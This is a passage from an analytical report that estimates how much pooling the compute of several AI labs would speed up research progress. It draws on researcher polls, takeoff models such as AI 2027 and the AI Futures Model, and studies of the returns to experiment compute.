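The effect of a change in compute also depends on how long a team has to adjust. A team that loses chips has to give up experiments immediately, but one that gains chips may need months to find good uses for them. Respondents weren't told how long teams would have to adapt.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the question about losses because they wanted to know what would happen if AI made every researcher 30 times as fast. Those researchers would have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour's worth of work. The supplement estimates that this would cut their progress per hour of work to 22% of what it was, so the lab would go 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times as fast. An elasticity of 0.40 would have given 26%, so they were assuming that deeper cuts do slightly more damage than that elasticity implies.

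A merger adds compute, so the answers about gains are more relevant than those about losses, and they are the lowest in the table. But the respondents probably needed less compute than frontier researchers do. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the answer about losses for this, which raised ε by a factor of 1.8, from 0.22 to 0.40. The same adjustment would raise the Slack figure for gains from 0.07 to 0.13, and the Twitter range from 0.08–0.30 to 0.14–0.54. The Twitter group probably needs a smaller adjustment, so its true range is likely between these two.

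### From one researcher to a whole lab

The polls asked people about their own research, but extra compute can affect a whole lab's progress quite differently. One reason is that the median doesn't reflect how much the researchers who need compute most would gain. Suppose that with ten times the compute, seven out of ten researchers would go 1.2 times as fast and the other three would go 4 times as fast. The median answer is 1.2, but if all ten contribute equally, the lab goes 2.04 times as fast. It would gain even more if those three were working on its most important problems.

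A lab can also use extra compute in ways an individual wouldn't consider, such as moving it between teams or testing ideas on much larger models. But if everyone runs more experiments at once, they will repeat more of each other's work, and an individual who imagines being the only one with extra chips has no reason to account for that.

The supplement's guess about a single team is easier to apply to a lab. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that if a company's most valuable team went from its normal 20% of the compute to all of it, the team would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because it would still spend much of its time writing code while the chips sat idle or did unimportant work. If a lab with five such teams, each using a fifth of the chips, got five times the compute, every team would have as much as the whole lab has now. If each team then went 1.5 times as fast, so would the lab, which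 gives an ε of 0.25. The lab would speed up more if it found a better way to divide the chips.

Online guesses about whole labs are in a similar range. The earlier guess that doubling Anthropic's chips would multiply its output by 1.18 implies an ε of 0.24. In another discussion, a participant expected algorithmic progress to be about half as fast with a fifth of the compute, which implies an ε of 0.43. This participant had checked the estimate against AI 2027's survey figures, so the two are not fully independent.

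Labs' spending provides a rough check on these opinions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the way labs divide their budgets, even if imperfect, reflects what managers believe about the returns to each input. Multiplying compute's share of research spending, 0.59 to 0.75, by a λ between 0.4 and 0.7 gives an ε of 0.24 to 0.53 for small increases in compute. This range is higher than most of the answers about gains but overlaps with the adjusted Twitter range.

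### How far to trust the answers

How a question is asked can change the answer a lot. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, five current or former employees of frontier labs imagined that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast, while compute grew at its usual rate. Asked directly, they expected overall progress to be 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. They also estimated separate benefits, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts and choosing better priorities. Multiplying those estimates together gave an average speedup of about 14 times.

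The same people therefore gave answers that differed by a factor of 2.8, and polling thousands of people wouldn't fix this discrepancy. If the answers to the question about ten times the compute were wrong by that factor, ε would be off by 0.45, more than the whole spread of estimates in the table.

"Research progress" is also ambiguous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked technical workers how much more value they created with AI tools, rather than how much faster they worked (METR 2026). According to Cunningham and colleagues, the workers estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR illustrates the difference with a researcher who saves a lot of time by using AI to build an interactive dashboard that isn't very important. Extra compute raises the same problem, because a researcher might use it to finish a large batch of tests much sooner without learning much from them.

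METR's survey is newer and more detailed than the polls, but it can't replace them because its questions were about AI tools. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents a later model from Kokotajlo's team, again uses a poll of researchers to estimate the return to experiment compute. The team writes that only some of the model's parameter values are based on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

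### Comparing labs with different amounts of compute

One could also try to estimate ε by comparing the progress of labs, which differ greatly in how much compute they have. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) and AI 2027 both cite DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the best models of its time even though its developer had limited access to chips. That example doesn't show how much faster DeepSeek would have progressed with more chips, or how much it learned from labs that had them.

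Ideas can spread quickly between labs, which affects every such comparison. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small team of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

If a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute stays eight months behind year after year, it is progressing as fast as the leader, so a simple comparison would give an ε of 0. But if the lab keeps up by copying, its pace depends partly on the leader's compute. A merged project would have nobody ahead of it to copy.

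Other differences between labs would make ε look too high. Good researchers want to work where there are plenty of chips, so some of the progress that seems to come from compute would actually come from better staff. Investors also give money for chips to labs that are already doing well, so some of the extra compute would be a result of a lab's success rather than its cause.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates σ by comparing four labs, but it doesn't avoid these problems, because it doesn't measure progress. Estimating ε from a similar comparison would also require measuring how quickly each lab's algorithms improved.

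### One lab over time

Following one lab over time removes some of the differences between labs. Whitfill and colleagues compared OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 with the time horizon of its models. Time horizon, a measure from METR, is how long people take to do the longest software tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. Both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. Using a model of research in which compute is the only input, they conclude that if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would also grow half as fast.

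This claim differs from the proportional rule, though it sounds similar, because it concerns how quickly compute grows over many years, while a merger raises the amount of compute once. We can infer only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth, so the study provides no estimate of how much faster research would go on the first day of a merger.

One lab's history also can't show which input caused its progress. OpenAI's staff grew along with its compute, and Whitfill and colleagues show in an appendix that if the two grow at similar rates, adding researchers to the model leads to the same equation. Anything else that grew steadily over those years, such as the amount of training data, would fit the progress about as well as compute does.

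Comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families holds algorithms fixed, because each family uses one set of algorithms and its models differ mainly in training compute. More training compute raised time horizons by a similar proportion in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within them. This is good evidence about the value of larger training runs, but not about the value of experiments, because nobody used the extra compute to look for better algorithms.

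### What past discoveries cost

Another approach is to estimate the compute researchers used to find past improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total number of operations in the original paper's experiments and the power of the hardware.

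Many of the improvements took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design that most language models now use, took about 4 × 10^19 operations, or about eleven hours on one H100 running at full theoretical speed. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Barnett estimates that researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of the improvements.

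However, among the improvements that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the number of operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the trend continues, the typical improvement of 2028 will take about 10^24 operations. Part of the increase may come from researchers using more compute because they have it. OpenAI's total compute has recently grown faster, by a factor of four a year, so if these trends hold, a leading lab will be able to run more experiments of this kind each year.

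Barnett's figures don't establish that extra compute is nearly useless, because they count only the experiments that researchers reported when they published a success. If one idea in a hundred works and each test uses the same compute, finding the one that works takes a hundred times the listed amount. The catalogue also omits many later tests on larger models, work that closed labs never published, and all improvements to later stages of training. Barnett warns that the figures show the compute researchers used, which may be more than the minimum they needed.

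The University of Chicago team discussed earlier concluded that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop. One critic replied that the three largest advances the team discussed, including the Transformer, were originally found with about 10^19 operations, roughly ten million times less than a frontier training run of the time. Barnett's low estimate of the compute used to develop the Transformer supports the critic.

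### Cheap to find, valuable at scale

Even when researchers find an improvement in a small experiment, most of its value may still depend on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half the compute, and all the tested changes together raised training efficiency by less than a factor of ten.

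Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. A factor of about 1,300 came from the switch to Transformers and a better way to divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. Everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6.

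The Transformer's advantage grew as labs trained larger models, even without improvements to its design. Some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may therefore come from larger training runs rather than new discoveries. A study that credited all of it to experiments would overestimate ε. In a merger, this kind of gain is part of the one-off jump from a larger final run, because pooling chips would make existing algorithms more valuable without speeding up the search for new ones.

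The extrapolation is very long, because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Gundlach and colleagues also don't know which rule each lab followed for dividing compute. Still, the history of that rule is a good argument for large experiments. Researchers at first recommended too little training text for large models, and later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models they had tested. Researchers may be able to discover an improvement with small experiments but not learn how it behaves at full scale.

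### What a clean measurement would need

The most direct test would be a simpler version of the randomised experiment that Cunningham and colleagues propose. A lab would give randomly chosen teams more compute without changing their staff. Random choice matters because managers normally give extra chips to the teams that seem most likely to use them well. To help predict the effect of a merger, the lab should increase compute around 2.5 to 4 times and run the test long enough for teams to plan and code new experiments.

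The lab would also need a good way to measure progress. Measuring how much each team's discoveries reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance would be better than counting finished experiments, which would reward busywork. The lab should measure this reduction on models of several sizes, because the value of an improvement can change with scale.

Such a test would be expensive. Suppose ε is 0.4 and the progress of similar teams typically varies by a factor of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of doubling compute, a lab would need about 100 teams with the extra chips and 100 without. If it quadrupled compute instead, it would need about 25 of each. Groups of AI agents might be cheaper to test than human teams, although they may not use compute in the same way.

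Teams in the same lab also share what they learn. If a team with extra chips makes a discovery and the others adopt it, the difference between them shrinks, and the test underestimates the return to compute. But if only a few teams get extra chips, they may avoid the duplication that would occur if every team got them, which pushes the estimate up. To measure the effect on a whole lab, researchers would need to compare groups that don't exchange results.

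Cunningham and colleagues also suggest surveying managers, which would be much cheaper and would still improve on the Twitter and Slack polls. Managers would judge a whole team or lab instead of their own work, and the question would be about doubling compute, which is closer to a real merger than multiplying it by ten. But managers compete for chips and may exaggerate what they could do with more. A lab could check their answers against its records of how research went after earlier increases in compute.

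## What speedup do takeoff models imply for a merger?

Takeoff models forecast how fast AI will improve once AI systems do much of the research. Although researchers built them to predict when powerful AI will arrive, not to study mergers, a model that links research to compute also implies how much a lab's research would speed up if it had its rivals' chips.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

The takeoff supplement to AI 2027 divides the path to superintelligence into stages. For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate W, the number of years human researchers would need without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips. They also estimate the AI R&D progress multiplier at the start of the stage (a) and at the end (b), and assume that it grows exponentially in between. The stage then takes

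calendar time = W × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For example, they estimate that people would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 over that stage, so the formula gives 0.30 years, or 3.6 months, which agrees with the median from their simulation.

The model published with the story doesn't cover the story's merger. Its formula doesn't include compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that training compute doesn't increase, and they list growth in training and experiment compute among the things they lacked time to model. The multiplier doesn't capture a merger either, because the pace with AI and the pace without it both assume OpenBrain's projected staff and chips, even when the AI belongs to another company.

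They left hardware out because they expected software to drive the fastest progress. A lab can use a better algorithm almost at once, while better chips take a long time to manufacture in large numbers. A merger avoids that delay because its chips already exist.

One step in the supplement does depend on compute. This is the estimate by Kokotajlo and Lifland, described earlier, that researchers who worked 30 times as fast, with a thirtieth of the compute per hour, would speed up a lab only about 7-fold. With a constant compute elasticity, the gain would be

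30 × (1/30)^ε = 30^(1−ε)

Under the proportional rule, ε is 1 and the gain is 1, so people working 30 times as fast would achieve nothing extra. The supplement builds on this step to estimate a multiplier of 26 for a superhuman AI researcher. With a gain of 1, that estimate would drop to about 4, all of it from having more and better researchers. AI 2027's fast takeoff therefore depends on returns to compute being well below proportional, but the scenario's appendix on arms control applies the proportional rule.

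In the formula, a higher ε also increases the gain from a merger and reduces the gain from faster work. With ε at 0.25, working 30 times as fast would speed up research 13-fold, while a merger with m at 2.5 would speed it up by 26%. With ε at 0.75, the same changes would speed it up 2.3-fold and twofold. It is therefore hard to believe both that AI labour alone will cause an explosion and that pooling chips will speed up research in proportion, at least over the same period.

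The supplement's figures also give a direct estimate for a lab whose researchers already work 30 times as fast. Tripling the lab's chips would raise the researchers' progress per hour of work from 22% of the usual amount to 40%, making research 1.8 times as fast. Interpolating between the figures gives a speedup of about 1.6 for m = 2.5 and 2.2 for m = 5.

### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* presents the AI Futures Project's newer model, which explicitly includes compute. For the years before a superhuman coder, the team's earlier model treated labour as the only input to software research. Adding experiment compute made the median forecast for a superhuman coder about a year later, out of a total change of about five years.

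In simplified form, the new model's main equations are:

X = (α C^(0.65ρ) + (1−α) L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ)

pace of algorithmic progress = T × X × A^(−β)

- X is experiment throughput, the rate at which the lab gets experiments done.
- C is experiment compute and L is coding labour. Both equal 1 before the merger.
- α is the weight on compute.
- ρ is −0.155 in the median estimate, which makes chips and coders weak complements (σ = 0.87).
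- T is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
- A and β have the same meaning as in the idea-production equation.

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 are default penalties for using more chips or coders at once. Doubling the chips multiplies their effect by 1.57 rather than 2, and doubling the coders multiplies theirs by 1.41. If compute were the only limit on research, ε would be 0.65, the highest value these settings allow. With a fixed number of coders, ε starts at 0.65 × α.

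The team's 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. With ρ at −0.155, this gives a rough range for α, from 0.90 at the lower limit to 0.44 at the upper. The table shows the speedup from pooling chips alone, with taste and coding labour unchanged.

| α | m = 2.5 | m = 3.5 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 1.29 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| 0.67 | 1.48 | 1.71 | 1.98 |
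| 0.90 | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.54 |
| 1 (compute is the only limit) | 1.81 | 2.26 | 2.85 |

For the merger in AI 2027, the speedup range of 1.29 to 1.70 implies an average elasticity between 0.28 and 0.58. This overlaps the upper part of the poll results but isn't independent evidence, because the AI 2027 team relied on a poll to set the return to compute.

If the merger also multiplies the number of coders by 2.5, the speedup is between 1.6 and 1.8 for any α. Adding researchers of the same quality doesn't raise T, because the model uses the average taste of a lab's researchers.

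Choosing the best people from every lab would raise average research taste. In the model, taste is lognormally distributed, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. If the merged project could draw on 2.5 times as many researchers from that distribution and kept the best 40%, it would have as many researchers as the leader had before, but their average taste would be 42% higher, which is about as much as the extra chips would add. A real project would gain less, because managers can't rank researchers perfectly and some of the best would refuse to join.

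*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) updated the team's model in August 2026 with two more ways to forecast when AI will fully automate coding. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue. These methods help estimate when full automation will happen, but they don't measure the return to experiment compute.

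### A tenth of the chips

One modeller used a modified version of the AI Futures Model to simulate a lab that loses 90% of the chips it uses to run experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. The lab's compute then stays constant, and the lab takes about six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8) to get from one capability milestone to the next as a lab whose compute stays constant without a cut.

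A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies an exponent of 0.78, far above most of the estimates of ε. The two exponents measure different things. ε describes the search for better algorithms, while the simulation also counts the loss of training compute. After the cut, the lab needs better algorithms to reach any given level of capability, and those are harder to find. If the elasticity is constant, the slowdown is

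10^((ε+β)/(1+β))

With ε at 0.5 and β at 1, for example, the slowdown is 5.6.

Applied in reverse to a merger, the same formula with an exponent of 0.78 implies that capabilities would improve twice as fast at m = 2.5. That figure is probably too high, because researchers in the polls expected to lose more from a cut than they would gain from an increase. The figure also isn't a research speedup as defined here, since much of the gain would come from training larger models. But a merger could still bring a capability milestone forward considerably, even if ε were low.

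### Models of the whole field

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model was an important predecessor of both models. It divides AI research into many tasks, which AI takes over as it improves. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the inputs to research depend on the share of tasks that AI has automated, the compute for running the AI, and the compute for experiments. A growth equation turns these inputs into better software. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives effective compute, which determines what the AI can do.

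Unlike AI 2027's takeoff forecast, this structure has a place for extra experiment compute. But the debate about Davidson's work has mostly concerned another parameter, r, which measures the return to accumulated research:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Each doubling of cumulative effort brings r doublings of efficiency. Davidson's best guess for r was 2 in 2022 and later fell to 1.2, while the figures in AI 2027's supplement imply about 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the gap mainly to different measures of progress. Davidson looked at how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland put more weight on how much compute old algorithms would need to match a new result, which could be enormous if the old algorithms scale badly.

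This disagreement matters a great deal for whether AI progress accelerates on its own, but it doesn't settle what a merger would add. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* explains that r combines the growing difficulty of new ideas with the losses from parallel work. We therefore can't work out λ from r alone, just as we can't from the ratio of λ to β.

In GATE, a later model by Epoch AI, investment as a share of world output drives software research. A merger moves chips from one company to another without changing total investment, so it would have no effect in GATE. That makes sense for a model of the whole economy, but not for one that tracks the leading lab.

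### Time horizons

In the time-horizon model by Whitfill and colleagues, experiment compute drives the idea-production equation described earlier, while training compute makes each new model more capable:

time horizon ∝ (A × training compute)^0.454

The exponent is estimated from the Llama and Qwen model families. It implies that multiplying training compute by 2.5 makes the time horizon about 1.5 times as long, even with the same algorithms. Time horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019, so this gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

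The extra experiments add to this gradually. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for the ratio λ/β, which means that 2.5 times the experiment compute eventually makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient as they would otherwise be. The time horizon ends up 2.25 times as long as without the merger, a total lead of about eight months. The time it takes to reach that lead depends on λ, which has no fixed value in the model. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that such adjustments have a half-life of months while compute grows at its current rate.

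An appendix adds human researchers to the model, with research effort equal to E^(1−α) L^α, where E is compute, L is labour and α is about 0.67. This gives labour twice as much weight as compute. But the 0.67 comes from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated it as compute's share, so the two weights may be swapped. Swapping them makes little difference in the case the appendix covers, where compute grows half as fast. It matters much more for a merger that pools only chips. If the merger multiplies compute by 2.5 (m = 2.5), research effort rises by a factor of 1.35 if compute's exponent is 0.33, and by 1.85 if it is 0.67, before any parallelization penalty.

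### Speedups for three mergers

The next table calculates speedup = m^ε for the values of ε from the polls and AI 2027's supplement, with the proportional rule for comparison. The merger in AI 2027 has an m of 2.5, the five-lab pool of late 2025 has an m of 3.5, and an m of 5 is the top of Berg and Ho's range for a project that combines most American AI compute.

| Source of ε | ε | m = 2.5 | m = 3.5 | m = 5 |
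|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll, low end | 0.08 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Supplement's guess about a single team | 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| Twitter poll, high end | 0.30 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
| Supplement's figure for a tenth of the compute | 0.40 | 1.44 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Proportional rule | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

With ε at 0.40, even the largest of these mergers doesn't quite double the pace of research. Doubling it would take 5.7 times the compute, and a 2.5-fold speedup, which the proportional rule gives for AI 2027's merger, would take almost ten times.

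All of these speedups assume that the project's tools can coordinate the extra research. Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, warns that they may not. If a lab's tools could coordinate only 1.5 times its present research, a merger would speed up research by the same amount whether m was 2.5 or 5, and research would be at most 1.5 times as fast. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, would raise that limit.

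### From a speedup to a date

If the leading lab needs another 12 months of research to reach some milestone, a merged project with a constant speedup of 1.44 would reach it in 8.3 months, saving 3.7 months. With a constant speedup of 2.5, it would take 4.8 months, saving 7.2.

AI 2027's supplement gives a median of about twelve months from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. But if the coder arrives in March 2027, the supplement's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. This uncertainty about how much work remains affects the date far more than whether the speedup is 1.44 or 2.5. A merger also saves less time the later it happens. If only three months of work remain when the labs merge, a speedup of 1.44 saves less than one month.

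Dividing the remaining time by a constant speedup also ignores that new ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project found a similar mistake in its earlier model of the years before a superhuman coder, which implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, the pace would stay doubled forever. Correcting this and lowering its estimates of how much AI helps in those years moved its median forecast about two years later.

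The equations from Whitfill and colleagues allow a similar correction for a merger. The next table shows how many months a merged project with m = 2.5 needs to match what the leader would have achieved alone in 12 months. It assumes that compute is the only limit on research, so λ equals ε, and that compute quadruples every year with or without the merger.

| ε | Constant speedup | Ideas get harder to find | Ideas get harder, and training runs are 2.5 times as large |
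|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.6 |

The first two columns of results measure progress in algorithms, while the last measures the capability of the finished model. In the simple calculation, the proportional rule brings the milestone forward by 3.5 months more than an elasticity of 0.40 does. The difference shrinks to about two months when the calculation assumes that ideas get harder to find, and to about one month when it also includes the larger training run.

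So over a single year, a forecaster who wrongly used the proportional rule might get the date of a milestone nearly right, but would credit faster research with much of the gain that came from the larger training run. The last column also overstates the gain from that run, because it treats the bigger model as available on the day of the merger, when training it would take weeks or months.

### Six weeks' delay, three days lost

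A recent forecast seems at first to show that compute hardly matters. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

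Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling puts the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, which the team considers a slight underestimate. This is more than nine-tenths shorter than the six-week delay.

The estimate shows that, in this model, postponing one training run slows progress only slightly if other research continues. By the same logic, a merger that only let the leader start its next run six weeks earlier would probably bring dangerous capabilities forward by just a few days. But the estimate does not measure ε, because Anthropic kept its chips and could go on running experiments. A merger would change how much compute the leader has for every later experiment and training run, rather than the starting date of one run.

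Delaying the use of better AI systems in research has a larger effect. Lifland also considers a rule that makes a lab wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research. If the lab followed it throughout takeoff, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to every new model, including those that help build later ones.

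Actual cuts in research compute have an even bigger effect. Dean and Larsen propose capping research on AI capabilities at 15% of a company's compute, and roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a lab spends 64% of its compute on this research before reallocation, so the cap would cut the compute for it by a factor of 4.3.

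We can't infer ε even from this estimate, because a mild slowdown over a long period can cause the same delay as a severe one over a short period. If a constant slowdown caused the whole delay, an elasticity of 0.40 would produce a one-year delay with about 15 months of work remaining, and the proportional rule would do so with less than four months remaining.

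## Does the return to compute change when AI systems do the research?

Most estimates of the compute elasticity come from people who spend most of their time on work that extra chips can't speed up. In a scenario like AI 2027, the merger happens later, when AI systems write the code and then take over the rest of the research. The elasticity could then rise towards 1, which would make the proportional rule roughly right. It could also fall to zero if the lab already has more AI researchers than it can coordinate.

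### Chips that no longer wait for code

AI 2027's takeoff supplement gives the main argument for a rise. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that five times the compute would make a company's best team only about 1.5 times as fast if the team writes its own code. Once a superhuman coder exists, they expect the same increase to make the team about five times as fast, since it could launch each experiment soon after the last one finished. The elasticity would rise from 0.25 to 1.

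The best defence of the proportional rule is that a lab could then run its projects one after another instead of side by side. If it had five equal projects, it could run the same experiments by giving each project all its chips for a fifth of the time, and each result would come sooner after its project began. With 2.5 times the chips, it could finish the whole programme 2.5 times as fast. The parallelization penalty wouldn't apply, because the lab would have no more experiments under way at once than before.

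The hypothetical 30-day research cycle from earlier, with 14 days of training runs and 16 days of planning, coding, analysis and integration, helps test this. The table assumes that training runs get shorter in proportion to the number of chips.

| Who does the work between runs | Length of cycle before the merger | Speedup, m = 2.5 | Speedup, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 days | 1.4 | 1.6 |
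| People, with AI that codes 30 times as fast | 23 days | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| AI that does all of it 30 times as fast | 15 days | 2.4 | 4.4 |

Automating only the coding gives much less than a fivefold speedup, because the other steps still take nine days. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect analysis and planning to become bottlenecks at that stage. Their figure fits much better at the later stage, when AI does everything except wait for the runs. The merger in AI 2027 happens at about that point, so the proportional rule is more reasonable there than it would be for a merger of today's labs.

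The speedup still depends on runs getting shorter. Reinforcement learning and training on repeated data gain much less from extra chips than ordinary pretraining does. If only half of the 14 days of runs could get shorter, the speedup in the bottom row at m = 2.5 would drop from 2.4 to 1.4.

The supplement's other figures suggest a lower return, with a speedup of about 1.6 at m = 2.5 for a lab whose researchers work 30 times as fast. These figures are weak evidence about AI researchers because they are based on a poll about losing compute, but they conflict with an elasticity of 1.

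Automated coding could also make research less dependent on chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect teams to look for smaller experiments, and labs to invest more in work that needs little compute, such as building complicated scaffolds (software that helps a model carry out long tasks). It is uncertain how far labs could reduce their need for compute this way. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses breakthroughs whose benefits appear only at large scale, including the Transformer. AI researchers with little compute for experiments might overlook such improvements, and pooled chips would help most with finding them.

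### Chips that run researchers

When AI does research, compute runs the researchers as well as their experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that OpenBrain could run 200,000 AI researchers in 2027 on 5% of its compute. If it kept the same share after the merger, it could run 500,000. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more generally that once AI researchers are as capable as human ones, adding effective compute can raise research productivity.

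How much the extra AI researchers add depends on how much of the work still needs people. Tadepalli models research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a share a. If the lab divides its labour well, its research capacity is

R = [a^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- X is the labour that AI supplies, measured in human researchers.
- L is the number of human researchers.
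- σ is how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61.

If a is above X/(L+X), people also work on tasks that AI could do, and R is simply L + X.

Suppose AI already supplies the labour of ten researchers for every human one, and a merger multiplies AI labour by 2.5 without adding people. The formula gives these results:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Increase in research capacity |
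|---|---|
| 50% | 1.14 times |
| 75% | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 2.4 times |

While people still have to do half the tasks, the additional AI researchers mostly wait for them. At 99%, the gain is nearly proportional.

Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, but a merger would increase that too. If the lab no longer needs people, every input to research rises by a factor of m, and so does research effort, which gives a speedup of m^λ. With m at 2.5 and λ at 0.5, the speedup is 1.58, compared with 1.26 for pooling only compute in a lab that depends equally on compute and people. So automation can raise ε as far as λ. To raise it from λ to 1, the lab must also avoid the losses from doing more research at once, either by finishing the same steps sooner or by coordinating its AI researchers almost perfectly.

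λ may be higher for AI than for human researchers, because a growing field may have to hire less able people, whereas the millionth copy of a model is as good as the first. But more copies may not make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the lab's models lack some important ability, the merger may help mainly by allowing the lab to train a better model.

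### Whether the lead fades

The idea-production equation discussed earlier implied that the lead from a merger stops growing after about eleven months, because the leading lab would have increased its own compute by then. But an intelligence explosion could be over before that lab can add many chips.

If compute stays fixed after the merger, the equation implies that the merged project improves its algorithms m^λ times as fast as the leader would have at the same level of algorithms. It therefore needs 1/m^λ of the time to reach any given level, whether or not better algorithms also supply more AI researchers. If the leader alone would take 12 months to get from automated research to superintelligence, a merged project with m = 2.5 and λ = 0.5 would take 7.6 months. When progress is accelerating, the ratio of their speeds on the same date would keep rising above 1.58, because the merged project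 would have better algorithms by then.

Economists disagree about whether such an acceleration could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it could only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% per point since coding agents launched, though they think it has been rising. In Tadepalli's simulations, which use different data, an intelligence explosion occurs 49% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a shortage of compute for experiments could weaken the feedback. A merger would only postpone that shortage.

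### A cap on useful research

These calculations assume that more research effort always helps a lab, even if each addition helps less. Trammell rejects this assumption in a model published in July 2026. His example is doubling a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do this with today's tools, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

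In his model, the scarcer of two things determines how much research effort counts:

effective research = min(R, P)

- R is the raw input to research, such as AI researchers and the chips they use.
- P is parallelization technology, expressed as the largest amount of research the lab's tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together.

Trammell's example of parallelization technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more compute at once.

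The next table shows the effect of a merger that suddenly makes R 2.5 times as large. The last column applies the usual parallelization exponent to whatever research is below the cap.

| P ÷ R before the merger | Increase in effective research | Speedup at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or more | 2.5 times | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 times | 1.41 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 times | 1.10 |
| 1 or less | None | 1 |

In the top row, the cap makes no difference. In the bottom row, the lab already has more AI researchers than it can coordinate, so ε is 0 until its tools improve.

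Whether a lab ends up in the bottom row depends on how quickly P grows once AI has automated research. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. P grows at least as fast as effective research inputs. The usual models then give the right answer, and a merger helps as much as they predict.
2. P grows faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs. An intelligence explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
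3. P grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

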